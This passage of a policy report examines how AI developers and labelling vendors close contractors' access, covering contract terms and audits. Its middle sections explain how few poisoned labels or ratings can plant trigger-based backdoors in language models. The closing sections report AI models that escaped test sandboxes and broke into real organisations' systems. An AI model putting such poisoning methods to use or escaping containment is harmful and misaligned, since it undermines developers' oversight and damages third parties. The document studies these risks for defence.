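Limiting the number of recipients also has a drawback, because organisations left out can't use the model to find their own flaws. Mozilla said it had used Mythos to identify and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Removing Mozilla from the programme would have made a leak slightly less likely but left those flaws open for longer. Blocking contractors who were evaluating other models would not have hindered this defensive work.

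## Bad labels that stay in the training data

Suppose Ruth's vendor has closed all her logins, she has deleted her folder of conversations, and what she remembers about the project is out of date. She no longer has permission, ability or possession, but the 3,000 ratings she submitted are still in the client's dataset. Closing her account sooner would not have changed those ratings, and if they were bad, the next model will learn from them.

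When bad labels stay in the training data, the developer has to find what a departed worker left behind, much as it would with a retained copy. This isn't retained access, because the worker doesn't enter any system after leaving.

### Careless, dishonest and malicious labels

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that a model learns something its developer didn't intend. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* distinguishes targeted attacks, which make a model produce outputs the attacker has chosen, from nontargeted ones, which make it worse in general. Most bad labels are not poisoning, because they come from careless or dishonest workers rather than malicious ones who want to change what the model learns. A careless worker is tired and picks the first reply, while a dishonest one may have a chatbot write her answers so that she gets paid without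 doing the work.

Dishonest work seems to be common. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarises an Inc. investigation into Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. According to internal documents, contributors flooded the project with gibberish, incorrect information and text from ChatGPT. Former contractors said that many of these contributors were still paid, and that some who were caught by Scale returned using a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from. Scale disputed the story and said it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers.

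Vendors on OpenAI's projects also remove people for using AI. One contractor told Cox that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Checkers look for repetitive wording and suspiciously fast work, but they aren't allowed to use AI-detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable. Mercor said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI, but it didn't say what happens to the answers that person has already submitted.

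AI-written answers probably make a model somewhat worse without ruining it. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham said models can deteriorate badly when trained on AI-generated material, but that even 10 per cent human data prevents this.

Cox also interviewed a contractor who had trained models for various AI companies and admitted to sometimes choosing the worst reply as sabotage and sometimes choosing at random. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating replies, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

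This is the closest to a public case of a labelling worker deliberately poisoning training data, and the only evidence is one anonymous person's account. Nobody has measured an effect on any model. There appears to be no documented case of a labelling worker planting a hidden behaviour in a developer's model, although a developer that found one would have little reason to publicise it.

The contractor's doubt is reasonable. Suppose honest workers pick the better of two replies 75 per cent of the time. If 20 workers out of 1,000 always picked the worse one, the group would still pick the better reply 73.5 per cent of the time, and the model would still learn to prefer it. But this holds only if honest workers rate the same sort of prompt as the saboteurs.

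### How few bad examples can be enough

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a specific trigger, such as an odd phrase. Honest workers' examples don't contain the trigger, so they don't contradict the poisoned ones. A developer's ordinary tests are unlikely to contain it either.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the largest experiment on how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest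 models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

The poisoned documents stood in for web pages, which labelling workers don't normally supply. In a second experiment, closer to contract work, Souly and colleagues trained an existing chatbot on example answers, some of which complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

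A worker who writes example answers supplies this kind of data. But the experiment assumed that an attacker could insert any example without a reviewer rejecting it. Souly and colleagues noted that attackers might infiltrate a developer's contractors, and that there had been less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to poison the web. They also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training.

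### Poisoned ratings

Ruth rates replies rather than writing them, which gives her less control over what the model learns. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a worker who adds a trigger to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful reply as the better one. They altered a public set of human ratings and used it to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts the score a person would give.

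Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the ratings, or 212 conversations, was enough to corrupt the smaller of the two reward models. When the trigger was present, that model scored the safer reply higher only 42.5 per cent of the time, down from 73 per cent. Without the trigger, it performed as well as before. The final chatbot was harder to corrupt, and the backdoor appeared in it only when about 5 per cent of the ratings, or some 2,100 conversations, were poisoned. One reason may be that the chatbot is trained on new replies that it writes and the reward model scores, so the attacker has no chance to mislabel them.

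The number of workers needed for an attack depends heavily on whether it requires a certain share of the data or a certain number of examples. On a project with 1,000 equally productive workers, 50 would have to conspire to corrupt 5 per cent of the ratings. One persistent worker might be able to supply a fixed number of bad examples. Rando and Tramèr thought the share mattered more for ratings, while Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered more for written examples. They studied different kinds of training, so both may be right.

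Rando and Tramèr also made the attack easier by having the same person write the prompt and rate the replies, with nobody checking the work. A Project Lily reviewer receives a real user's conversation and presumably can't add a trigger to it. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls a worker who can change only the rating arguably the most realistic attacker.

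Later results are mixed. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the ratings. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work in which poisoning 0.5 per cent of the ratings planted a backdoor in a model trained this way. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers poisoned 10 per cent of the ratings to favour replies with a negative stance towards AI. The models learned to prefer nearly all of the poisoned replies, but this preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote.

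Bad examples from one stage of training can also combine with bad ratings from another. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used poisoned example answers to plant a backdoor in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Training on clean ratings then reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero. When they poisoned 1 per cent of the ratings with the same trigger, the backdoor worked on nearly every test prompt.

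A developer that tests only the finished model could therefore conclude that a departed worker's examples were harmless and reuse them. But two unconnected saboteurs would be unlikely to help each other by accident. When Sanderson and colleagues gave the two attackers different triggers, the earlier attacker's trigger had little or no effect.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that good labels from other workers can strengthen the effect of a bad batch rather than dilute it. In one experiment, they trained two small models on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and received a 19th-century name that is no longer in use. When Michael asked the models general questions, they answered in a 19th-century manner at most 10 per cent of the time.

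The researchers then added 20,000 clean examples, in which replies to users with other names gave current bird names. The share of old-fashioned replies to Michael rose to 72 per cent in one model and 77 per cent in the other, but stayed low for everyone else.

Their explanation is that every request for a bird in the first dataset came from Michael, so nothing in the data showed whether the old-fashioned style went with birds or with him. Training tended to link the style to bird requests. In the clean examples, other people who asked about birds got modern names, which left Michael as the explanation for the old-fashioned ones.

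The same thing happened with a harmful trait. The poisoned examples showed a chatbot gaming the way its work was graded, under an instruction to aim only at passing. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned replies about 7 per cent of the time under that instruction, much like an untrained model. When 80 per cent of the training examples were clean, the rate was 16 per cent, and it didn't rise under an ordinary instruction.

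This finding matters for labelling projects because they routinely mix many people's work. A developer that tests a vendor's batch by training a small model on it alone could approve a batch that does harm once it is mixed with the rest of the data. But the experiments used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, every poisoned example shared the same trigger, and in at least one experiment the effect needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. A worker who is merely careless is unlikely to produce enough bad examples with a shared trigger. A developer that knows which items a worker labelled could run a better test by training once on the full mixture and once without that worker's items, then comparing the results.

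### Limiting one worker's influence

The most direct protection is to have several people rate the same replies and take the majority view. If honest workers are right 80 per cent of the time, the majority of three will be right on about 90 per cent of items. If a saboteur who always chooses wrongly replaces one of them, the figure falls to 64 per cent, compared with zero if he rated the items alone. With five raters, including the saboteur, it is about 82 per cent. However, the developer has to pay for three or five ratings instead of one. Rando and Tramèr suggest the cheaper precaution of having one person write the prompt and another rate the replies.

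A vendor can also hide test questions with known answers among the real ones. If the pass mark is 16 out of 20, a worker who chooses between two replies at random has about a 0.6 per cent chance of passing. About 4 per cent of honest workers who are right nine times in ten would fail, so a vendor should check a worker's other work before removing them. Hidden questions are much less useful against a worker who has a chatbot answer everything, because the chatbot may get them right. They also don't catch a saboteur who works honestly except on prompts with a trigger. Former workers may remember the questions and pass them on, so the vendor has to keep writing new ones.

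In an audit, a more trusted person redoes a random sample of each worker's items. An auditor who checks 5 per cent of the items has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad item if there are 10, and an over 99 per cent chance if there are 100. Audits are therefore more likely to catch lazy workers than saboteurs who mislabel only a few items. AATMF, an online catalogue of attacks on AI, also recommends looking for groups of workers who agree closely with each other but not with the known answers, since several saboteurs could otherwise outvote an honest colleague.

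### Knowing whose labels to remove

These checks often identify a bad worker only after she has submitted thousands of items, and perhaps after she has left. Suppose a client's dataset holds a million ratings, and an audit in December finds that one worker, Ruth, had been rating at random since June. If each rating has a code identifying the worker, an engineer can remove Ruth's 3,000 ratings in minutes. Without the codes, the client has to keep all the ratings, discard them all, or pay people to check them again.

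Some vendors keep records by worker, such as the performance labels that Ticong describes in Scale AI's exposed spreadsheets. These help a vendor remove bad data only if it can also trace each item to the worker who produced it. Ideally, the record for each item also includes the date, the version of the labelling guide and the models trained on the item.

If an administrator deletes Ruth's account instead of disabling it, some systems destroy this record by replacing her name on everything she did with "deleted user". If six people share a login, the client can remove one person's work only by removing everyone's. The developer should also hold the codes itself, in case the vendor closes down as Sama did. It doesn't need the workers' names, which the vendor can keep separately and delete on a schedule.

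Removing a group of workers' labels can substantially change a dataset. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered out highly inconsistent raters in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Some of those raters may have been inconsistent because they found the questions hard, not because they were sabotaging the data. A developer should therefore set suspect labels aside rather than delete them, so that it can restore them if it has misjudged a worker.

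Removing Ruth's ratings from the dataset doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. The developer can retrain the model without them, which is expensive, or train it further on clean data. Clean training slowly weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, but in Sanderson and colleagues' work the backdoor only became inactive and was still in the model. If the developer has recorded which models were trained on Ruth's ratings, it at least knows which ones to test again.

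## How developers and vendors agree to close access

A developer has to know that a worker has left before it can close her account or set aside her labels. The vendor usually finds out first, but the developer often controls the account. The vendor has little reason to hurry, because late notice doesn't hurt it unless someone misuses the account, and even then the developer bears most of the harm. A contract can change this by giving the vendor a deadline for reporting departures and the developer a right to check. OpenAI has published terms of this kind in several documents that don't entirely agree.

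### A resignation on a Friday evening

In a hypothetical case, Daniel is an engineer at a consulting firm that works for OpenAI. He has separate accounts on his firm's document store, an OpenAI system and the network of an OpenAI customer. He resigns with immediate effect at 6 p.m. on a Friday.

His firm has agreed to OpenAI's *Professional services security measures*, the June 2026 terms for staffing and service firms. Under these terms, the firm must close his access to its own systems within one business day. OpenAI and the customer manage his other two accounts, so the firm must notify both within two hours. It also has 24 hours to correct the staffing plan it gave OpenAI before the work began.

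| What has to happen | Latest time under the terms |
|---|---|
| The firm notifies OpenAI and the customer | 8 p.m. on Friday |
| The firm takes Daniel off the staffing plan | 6 p.m. on Saturday |
| The firm closes his account on its own systems | Monday evening, or Tuesday evening if Monday is a public holiday |
| OpenAI and the customer close the accounts they manage | No deadline |
| The firm reviews everyone's access and finds what it missed | Up to about three months later |

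Daniel could therefore keep reading his firm's documents for three days, or four over a holiday weekend, without the firm missing its deadline. The notice to OpenAI goes out much sooner, but sending it doesn't close his OpenAI account. If nobody at OpenAI reads the notice until 9 a.m. on Monday, the account stays open for at least 63 hours. OpenAI may well have an internal deadline for acting on these notices, but the published terms don't include one. They also don't give firms an address for reporting departures, though they do give one for reporting incidents.

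The two hours also start at the termination itself, not when the firm's security team hears about it. If a manager accepts Daniel's resignation and goes home without telling anyone, the two hours may pass before the security team knows. In a chain like Project Lily's, where one company recruits reviewers and another pays them, the news might have to pass through both.

OpenAI could use the staffing plan to close accounts without relying on someone to read a message. Every night, a program could compare the plan with the list of open accounts and disable any account whose owner was no longer on the plan. Daniel would then lose his OpenAI account by Saturday night, provided the firm had taken him off the plan on time. An engineer removed by mistake would complain the next morning, but nobody would complain if the firm forgot to remove someone who had left. That is presumably why OpenAI also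 makes firms attest from time to time that the plan is accurate.

Counting the deadline in business days matters more when a vendor has high turnover. In the earlier example of a vendor with 10,000 workers, about 67 left each day. If departures were spread evenly through the week and the vendor always took the full business day to close access, an average of about 95 departed workers would still have live accounts, compared with 67 under a 24-hour deadline. The number would peak at about 200 on Sunday evening, when few people are likely to be watching the logs.

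The terms do help with a legal problem from Frances Eddings's case, where no contract tied Jude Denis's permission to her job. They allow a person access only while he is on the approved staffing plan and has a business need for it. The firm must also have its staff acknowledge the terms when they start. Daniel would find it hard to argue that he still had permission on Saturday morning, even if all three of his accounts worked.

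### Which terms cover a labelling vendor

Ruth's vendor may not have agreed to the same terms as Daniel's firm. The professional services measures don't mention data labelling, and many of their clauses concern firms that work for OpenAI's customers. Their definition of services ends with "other services", so a contract could apply them to a labelling vendor. But OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures*, from June 2025, are the more obvious fit, because they apply to any supplier of goods, services or software.

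OpenAI's *Supplier Code of Conduct*, updated in October 2026, supports this reading. It has a section on "human data" firms, whose work includes labelling, model evaluation and red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). For handling incidents, it refers all suppliers to the general security measures. The individual contracts aren't public, and some labelling vendors may have accepted stricter terms.

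If Ruth's vendor signed only the general measures, most of the coordination problem remains unsolved. The vendor has to keep a current list of people with access to its systems, but it doesn't have to give OpenAI the list, and the measures don't explicitly require it to tell OpenAI when somebody leaves. This matters most when OpenAI runs the labelling platform, because the vendor then has no account to close and no stated duty to tell OpenAI that one should be closed.

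The one-business-day deadline in the general measures also runs from a worker's "transfer or termination". When the client cancelled Ruth's project, she was neither transferred nor terminated, because her vendor hoped to offer her another project. On a literal reading, the deadline never started, and she could keep her permissions for the old project until the next quarterly access audit. The vendor would probably be breaking the rule on least privilege in the meantime, but that rule has no deadline. The professional services measures handle this case better because they also count a change of role and require a continuing business need.

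Under the general measures, a supplier has to manage and encrypt the computers that process OpenAI's data. A vendor probably couldn't do this for thousands of freelancers who work at home on their own machines, unless the data stays on a remote desktop. The professional services measures ban devices that the firm doesn't manage, unless OpenAI approves them in writing. They also require the firm to be able to wipe a device remotely, so Daniel's firm could erase his work laptop on Friday night.

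OpenAI's code of conduct requires suppliers to provide, on reasonable request, records of all their workers, including agency and contract workers, with the dates they started and finished. The clause also covers workers' ages and any fees they paid, so its main purpose is evidently to check labour standards. But an OpenAI engineer could also compare the finishing dates with login records to find every account that someone used after its owner had left.

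### Seven years of data, one year of audits

The terms differ even more on what a contractor may keep. The professional services measures require a firm to keep confidential data for seven years and then destroy it, unless the contract or a data-handling plan sets another period. Confidential data is defined to include almost everything the firm receives from OpenAI or produces for it, not only the invoices and staffing records for which seven years would make sense. For data belonging to OpenAI's customers, the firm must instead follow the data-handling plan or keep the data no longer than it needs or has approval for.

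OpenAI's right to inspect the firm's records and premises ends one year after the agreement does, and the firm has to keep its security logs for only one year. If the agreement ends on 31 December 2026, OpenAI can inspect until the end of 2027, but the firm might still hold some of the data at the end of 2033. For those six years, OpenAI would have no right under these measures to inspect the firm and see who can open the data. If an engineer copied files in March 2027 and they turned up online in 2029, the firm might already have deleted the log that could identify him.

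The terms set no end date on OpenAI's right to ask for evidence that the firm has disposed of the data. A disposal certificate in 2034 would offer some reassurance, but it couldn't show what had happened to the files in the years before. It would make more sense for the right to inspect to last as long as the firm holds the data, and for the firm to keep the access logs as long as it keeps the files.

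OpenAI's October 2023 *Supplier Data Processing Addendum* is much stricter. When the agreement ends, the supplier must delete or return all of OpenAI's data, as OpenAI chooses, and certify that it has done so. The rule covers all information the supplier receives from OpenAI, not just personal data, and the only exception is for data the law requires the supplier to keep.

| | General supplier measures | Professional services measures | Data processing addendum |
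|---|---|---|---|
| Data when the agreement ends | Delete or return, as OpenAI chooses | Keep for seven years by default | Delete or return, as OpenAI chooses, and certify it |
| Backups | Delete on the supplier's own schedule | Same period as other confidential data | No exception for backups |
| OpenAI's right to inspect | Until one year after the agreement | Until one year after the agreement | When the law or a regulator requires it, or OpenAI suspects a breach |

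The addendum overrides anything in the agreement that conflicts with it. A firm that signed both the addendum and the professional services measures should therefore delete OpenAI's data at the end, not keep it for seven years. A lawyer who compares the documents would probably work this out, but an administrator who has only the security measures could keep the files in good faith. The backup rules also conflict, so a vendor that keeps monthly backups for a year could satisfy the general measures and still breach the addendum.

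The addendum is weaker on inspections. OpenAI usually has to give ten business days' written notice, although it can skip this if it suspects a data breach. The notice gives a vendor enough time to close overdue accounts before the inspection, so an auditor should check when each account was closed, not only whether it is closed now.

### Other terms and standards

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published comparable terms for its suppliers. Its *Claude Partner Network Agreement* sets rules for firms in its partner programme, rather than for suppliers that label data or test unreleased models.

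General standards give a better idea of what an agreement could include. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security standards, introduced its AI Controls Matrix in 2025. The 2026 update includes a section on securing models (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). The matrix's requirement on departures, IAM-07, is only that an organisation remove or change people's access "in a timely manner".

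Guidance for model developers is more demanding. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommends immediately removing access to systems for training, storing and deploying models when someone leaves or changes project role. It also recommends cancelling API keys and open sessions along with passwords, and disabling or flagging dormant accounts. OpenAI's terms refer to revoking "access" but don't specify whether that includes shared keys.

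A developer that followed this guidance would fill the gap in Daniel's table, because it would have its own duty to act as soon as the firm's notice arrived. The guidance is less clear about Ruth's case, because a labelling platform isn't a system for training or deploying models, so the word "immediately" may not apply to it.

The same guidelines suggest reviewing access quarterly, although the matrix requires a review only once a year. They also recommend comparing permissions with the dates of active projects, to prevent "lingering access after model hand-off". This is probably the most useful sentence in the document for labelling work, because it would catch accounts like Ruth's. She is still on the vendor's books, so a reviewer who checks only whether each account belongs to a current worker will approve hers, even though the project it was for closed weeks ago.

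An older version of IAM-07, written for cloud services and reproduced in CSF Tools' *IAM-07*, also includes guidance that a provider should tell its customers, where applicable, when it removes someone's access to their data. In labelling work, the vendor is the provider and the developer is the customer, so this comes close to what OpenAI asks of its professional services firms. The guidance doesn't specify how many hours the provider has to give notice.

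Some public bodies do set a specific deadline. The Massachusetts Comptroller's *Revocation of security access required within 24 hours of major employment change* requires the state's government departments to remove a person's access within 24 hours of a retirement, transfer, termination or suspension. Under that rule, Daniel's firm would have until 6 p.m. on Saturday instead of Monday evening. A government department has an easier job, since it usually employs the person and runs the account. But a vendor fully controls the accounts on its own systems, so a 24-hour deadline seems reasonable for closing those.

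### Checking that accounts are closed

A written deadline doesn't show that anyone meets it. OpenAI asks its suppliers for independent reviews such as a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an accountant tests whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. For departures, that means testing whether the company closed the accounts of people who left. A Type 1 report covers only whether the procedure for closing them was suitably designed on a particular date.

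METR, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, has a Type 1 certification. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes periodic access reviews as a backstop and says that ordinary procedures for adding and removing people handle the "vast majority" of changes. That is how the system ought to work, but METR gives no figures, such as how many accounts its last review found still open or how long their owners had been gone.

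An auditor can estimate how many departed workers' accounts are still open by checking a sample. If she picks 50 people at random who have left a vendor and finds all their accounts closed, she can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 6 per cent of all departed workers' accounts are open. For a vendor that loses 2,000 workers a month, 6 per cent would still be 120 accounts from each month's departures. If she checked 300 people and found all their accounts closed, the limit would fall to about 1 per cent. She should choose the names from the payroll, because a list of accounts the vendor has closed would leave out the ones it forgot.

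Developers can be slow to remove access too, according to one account from inside OpenAI. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher whom the company fired in autumn 2026, says that she asked it nearly a year earlier to remove her access to an executive's email, and that it never did. She says she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. According to her account in The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing the email, though a spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI says it dismissed Wang and two colleagues for breaking its rules on sensitive information, which all three dispute.

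If Wang is right, a request to remove access went unanswered for months even though it came from the person who held it. She was a current employee, not a contractor whose job had ended, but a vendor's notice about a stranger would be less likely to get attention. That makes the lack of a deadline for OpenAI's own accounts look more serious.

### The case for giving contractors less

A developer could give contractors only the access they need for the job, instead of relying on closing access afterwards. The argument is that whatever a contractor can open may stay with her after the work ends, as an account that still works, a copy or a memory, and that nobody can reliably take all of it back.

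A developer that compares its accounts with a staffing list every night could close nearly all former workers' accounts within a day. But nobody can take back material that a worker has remembered, copied or photographed, such as a project guide or a set of conversations.

Dividing the material among workers can greatly reduce the damage from a leak. Suppose 100 people work on 100,000 conversations, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking everything she can open. If all of them can open the whole set, the expected loss is about 9,500 conversations. If each can open only her own 1,000, the expected loss is 100. The chance that somebody leaks something is about 10 per cent in both cases, but the leak is far smaller in the second. This doesn't work for the guide, because every worker needs to read all of it.

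A theft from METR illustrates the benefit. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server through an app that was supposed to require a login. The app, mostly written by an AI, had a flaw that disabled the login without warning. An attacker found the server and got an agent's API key by asking the agent for it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free (METR, 2026).

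The researcher had no access to unreleased models or confidential data, so the attacker could use the key only for models that anyone can pay to use. If METR had given every researcher access to unreleased models, the attacker might have had three weeks with one. Nobody's engagement had ended in this case, but a key that a departed researcher had left on a forgotten server would have posed the same risk, also limited by the access that researcher had been given.

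METR took so long to notice partly because its evaluations routinely use huge numbers of requests and produce odd errors. METR also had no way at the time to set a spending limit on the key. It has since added spending alerts where it can, made its credentials expire sooner and tightened its rules on putting them on outside machines.

The most obvious drawback of restricting access is slower work. If 1,000 workers at $21 an hour each waited ten minutes a day for someone to approve a request, the delay would cost $3,500 a day. A large developer would hardly notice that, but a freelancer paid by the task might, because she could lose ten minutes' earnings herself. OpenAI's code of conduct forbids suppliers to require unpaid work, though a vendor might not count waiting as work. Delay also matters more on a project that lasts a week than on one that lasts a year, which is probably why supervisors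 share open links and team passwords.

Tighter access can also mean more surveillance of workers, because a vendor needs to know who people are to decide what they may open, and it may watch what they do to enforce the rules. OpenAI's professional services measures require strict identity checks and a search for criminal records everywhere a person has lived or worked in the previous seven years, or longer if the law allows. That may be reasonable for an engineer who will enter a customer's network, but it would be a lot to ask of someone who will rate chatbot replies for two weeks.

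The checks also create data that can be stolen, such as the identity documents that attackers claimed to have taken from Mercor. In its code, OpenAI tells labelling firms to limit monitoring data to legitimate purposes, protect it and explain its use to workers, but sets no date for deleting it.

Limiting what workers can open can reduce the need to monitor them. A worker who can open only one batch of conversations, on a remote desktop that blocks downloads, can't take much with her, so the vendor has less reason to take screenshots of her work every five minutes. A developer that cares about both security and workers' privacy should prefer limiting access over recording everything workers do.

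### METR's access at Anthropic

The argument is weakest for evaluation partners, because their job is to find what a developer has missed or would prefer not to publicise. Charnock and colleagues point out that outside evaluators often get limited access and little time, which can make their results less rigorous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

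A planned access period can be too short for the work, as an investigation at OpenAI showed in 2026. The AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research were investigating how agents running on OpenAI's models had hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If OpenAI had closed their access after the planned two days, they would have had to write their report without those transcripts.

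On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic called this "employee-like access", according to the Wall Street Journal. The six do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture (internal design) of Anthropic's models.

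Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a planned three-tier system, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

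This arrangement is about as far from "give contractors less" as a developer can go, yet the access may be easier to close than on an ordinary labelling project. Anthropic knows the six people by name and owns the hardware they use, so it can presumably disable their accounts without waiting for METR to report a departure. Removing 5,000 freelancers who work on private laptops is much harder for a vendor, even though each freelancer can see far less. For evaluators, the argument supports using fewer people, the developer's own equipment and a fixed end date more convincingly than it supports showing them less.

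Early signs suggest that deep access is worth the risk. In spring 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. According to METR's *Updates*, METR and Redwood staff did the same at OpenAI in the autumn and also found some. A tester who could only send prompts to a finished model would probably have found none of these.

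But evaluators still know what they learned after they return the laptop. Reuters reports that developers worry about embedded evaluators taking secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion include having the developer's employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's professional services measures already include a similar rule for staff on an engagement.

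Both rules apply only to simultaneous work. An evaluator could finish at one developer on a Friday and start at its rival on Monday, with her memory of the first job still fresh. A waiting period of several months would address this, but few people can do this work. If each developer made its former evaluators wait half a year, there might be too few available to carry out evaluations.

Anthropic deals with memory more directly by withholding model architecture from evaluators, who can't remember what they never saw. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic said this kind of information had a high risk of leaking, according to The Wall Street Journal. But architecture can matter for safety. The three researchers OpenAI fired say they had warned the company about possible new designs that would make models harder to understand or control. An outside evaluator who can't see a model's design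 may not be able to tell whether it has that problem.

Attackers also target evaluators that have deep access to models. In May 2026, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their logins. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database of unpublished results that was supposed to cover only non-sensitive models but included some data from sensitive ones. METR found no sign that the attackers had read any of it. An outside researcher reported the flaw, and METR has since separated its public systems from its internal ones. A developer's secrets can therefore leak from an evaluator's old results even after the evaluator's access to the model has ended.

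A developer's power to close access quickly is a safeguard, but it can also be a threat to outside evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence PBC and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood admitted that a related worry influenced their write-up of the OpenAI investigation. They didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter whose requests include protection from retaliation.

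An agreement with an evaluator should therefore set the date on which access ends and require the developer to give a written reason for ending it sooner. An agreement with a labelling vendor doesn't need these terms. Anthropic could still disable a stolen account within minutes under such a clause, but it would have to give its reason in writing if it shut out all six METR employees in the week they were due to publish.

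## Reporting an incident that began at a vendor

A developer can close an evaluation partner's accounts on the agreed date and still learn months later that something went wrong during the tests. In July 2026, several developers learned that a test environment run by Irregular, an evaluation partner, had been open to the public internet. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had been told in the test instructions that there was no internet access. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had got into real organisations' systems, mostly while believing those systems were part of the exercise.

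Irregular was still working for its clients, so its access had not outlasted an engagement. The incident is still relevant because nobody noticed the fault until after the test runs had finished, and a client whose contract had ended by then would have needed the same warning.

### Occurrence, discovery, notice and disclosure

A security incident occurs when a person or program gets into a system, or takes, changes or destroys data, without permission. Contracts often count a reasonable suspicion of one as an incident too, because a company may need weeks to be sure.

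It helps to separate the dates of the misuse, its discovery, the notice to the client and the public disclosure. Suppose somebody uses a former worker's login on 3 March to copy a client's conversations. The vendor discovers this in a log review on 10 June and notifies the client on 12 June, and the client makes it public on 20 July. Better monitoring could have shortened the 99 days before discovery. A contract can limit how long the vendor takes to notify the client after discovery. The client decides when to tell the public, unless a law sets a deadline.

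The dates don't always come in that order. Mercor publicly confirmed its breach by 1 April but wrote to the affected workers on 25 June. The public learned of the unauthorised use of Mythos from a journalist.

### How the fault came to light

The trigger was an unrelated incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, in which its models escaped from an isolated test and reached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was running the test internally, so that incident did not begin at a vendor. Some reports have confused the two incidents, including Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, which wrongly connects Irregular with the Hugging Face breach.

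Anthropic responded by reading transcripts of its own tests. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began on Thursday 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, at least twelve weeks before. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the incidents, nor had the first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached.

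The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and the three incidents involved only six of them. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of finding any of the six. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* similarly reports that such incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It adds that monitoring tools flag most of what happens in a log that is meant to contain attacks.

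An alarm on any outgoing connection would have been a simpler check than reading transcripts, which didn't work. A sealed environment should never contact the internet, so the alarm would not have had to judge whether an attack looked suspicious. Anthropic accepts that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. For those tests, the alarm would have to ignore approved addresses.

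### Who told whom

Press reports in September gave the impression that Irregular had given the first warning. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, wrote that Irregular had told all four developers in late July. But according to Anthropic's dated account, Anthropic notified Irregular on Monday 27 July. Irregular's own post is consistent with this, because the company wrote that it acted "after working with one of our customers on the issue".

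OpenAI says Irregular notified it on 29 July. Google also heard from Irregular in late July, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. Anthropic therefore probably told Irregular, which then told the others. Meta didn't say in its public statement when it found out.

| Developer | When the tests ran | How the developer learned | When the public learned |
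|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Earliest in April | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Not stated | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August, from OpenAI |
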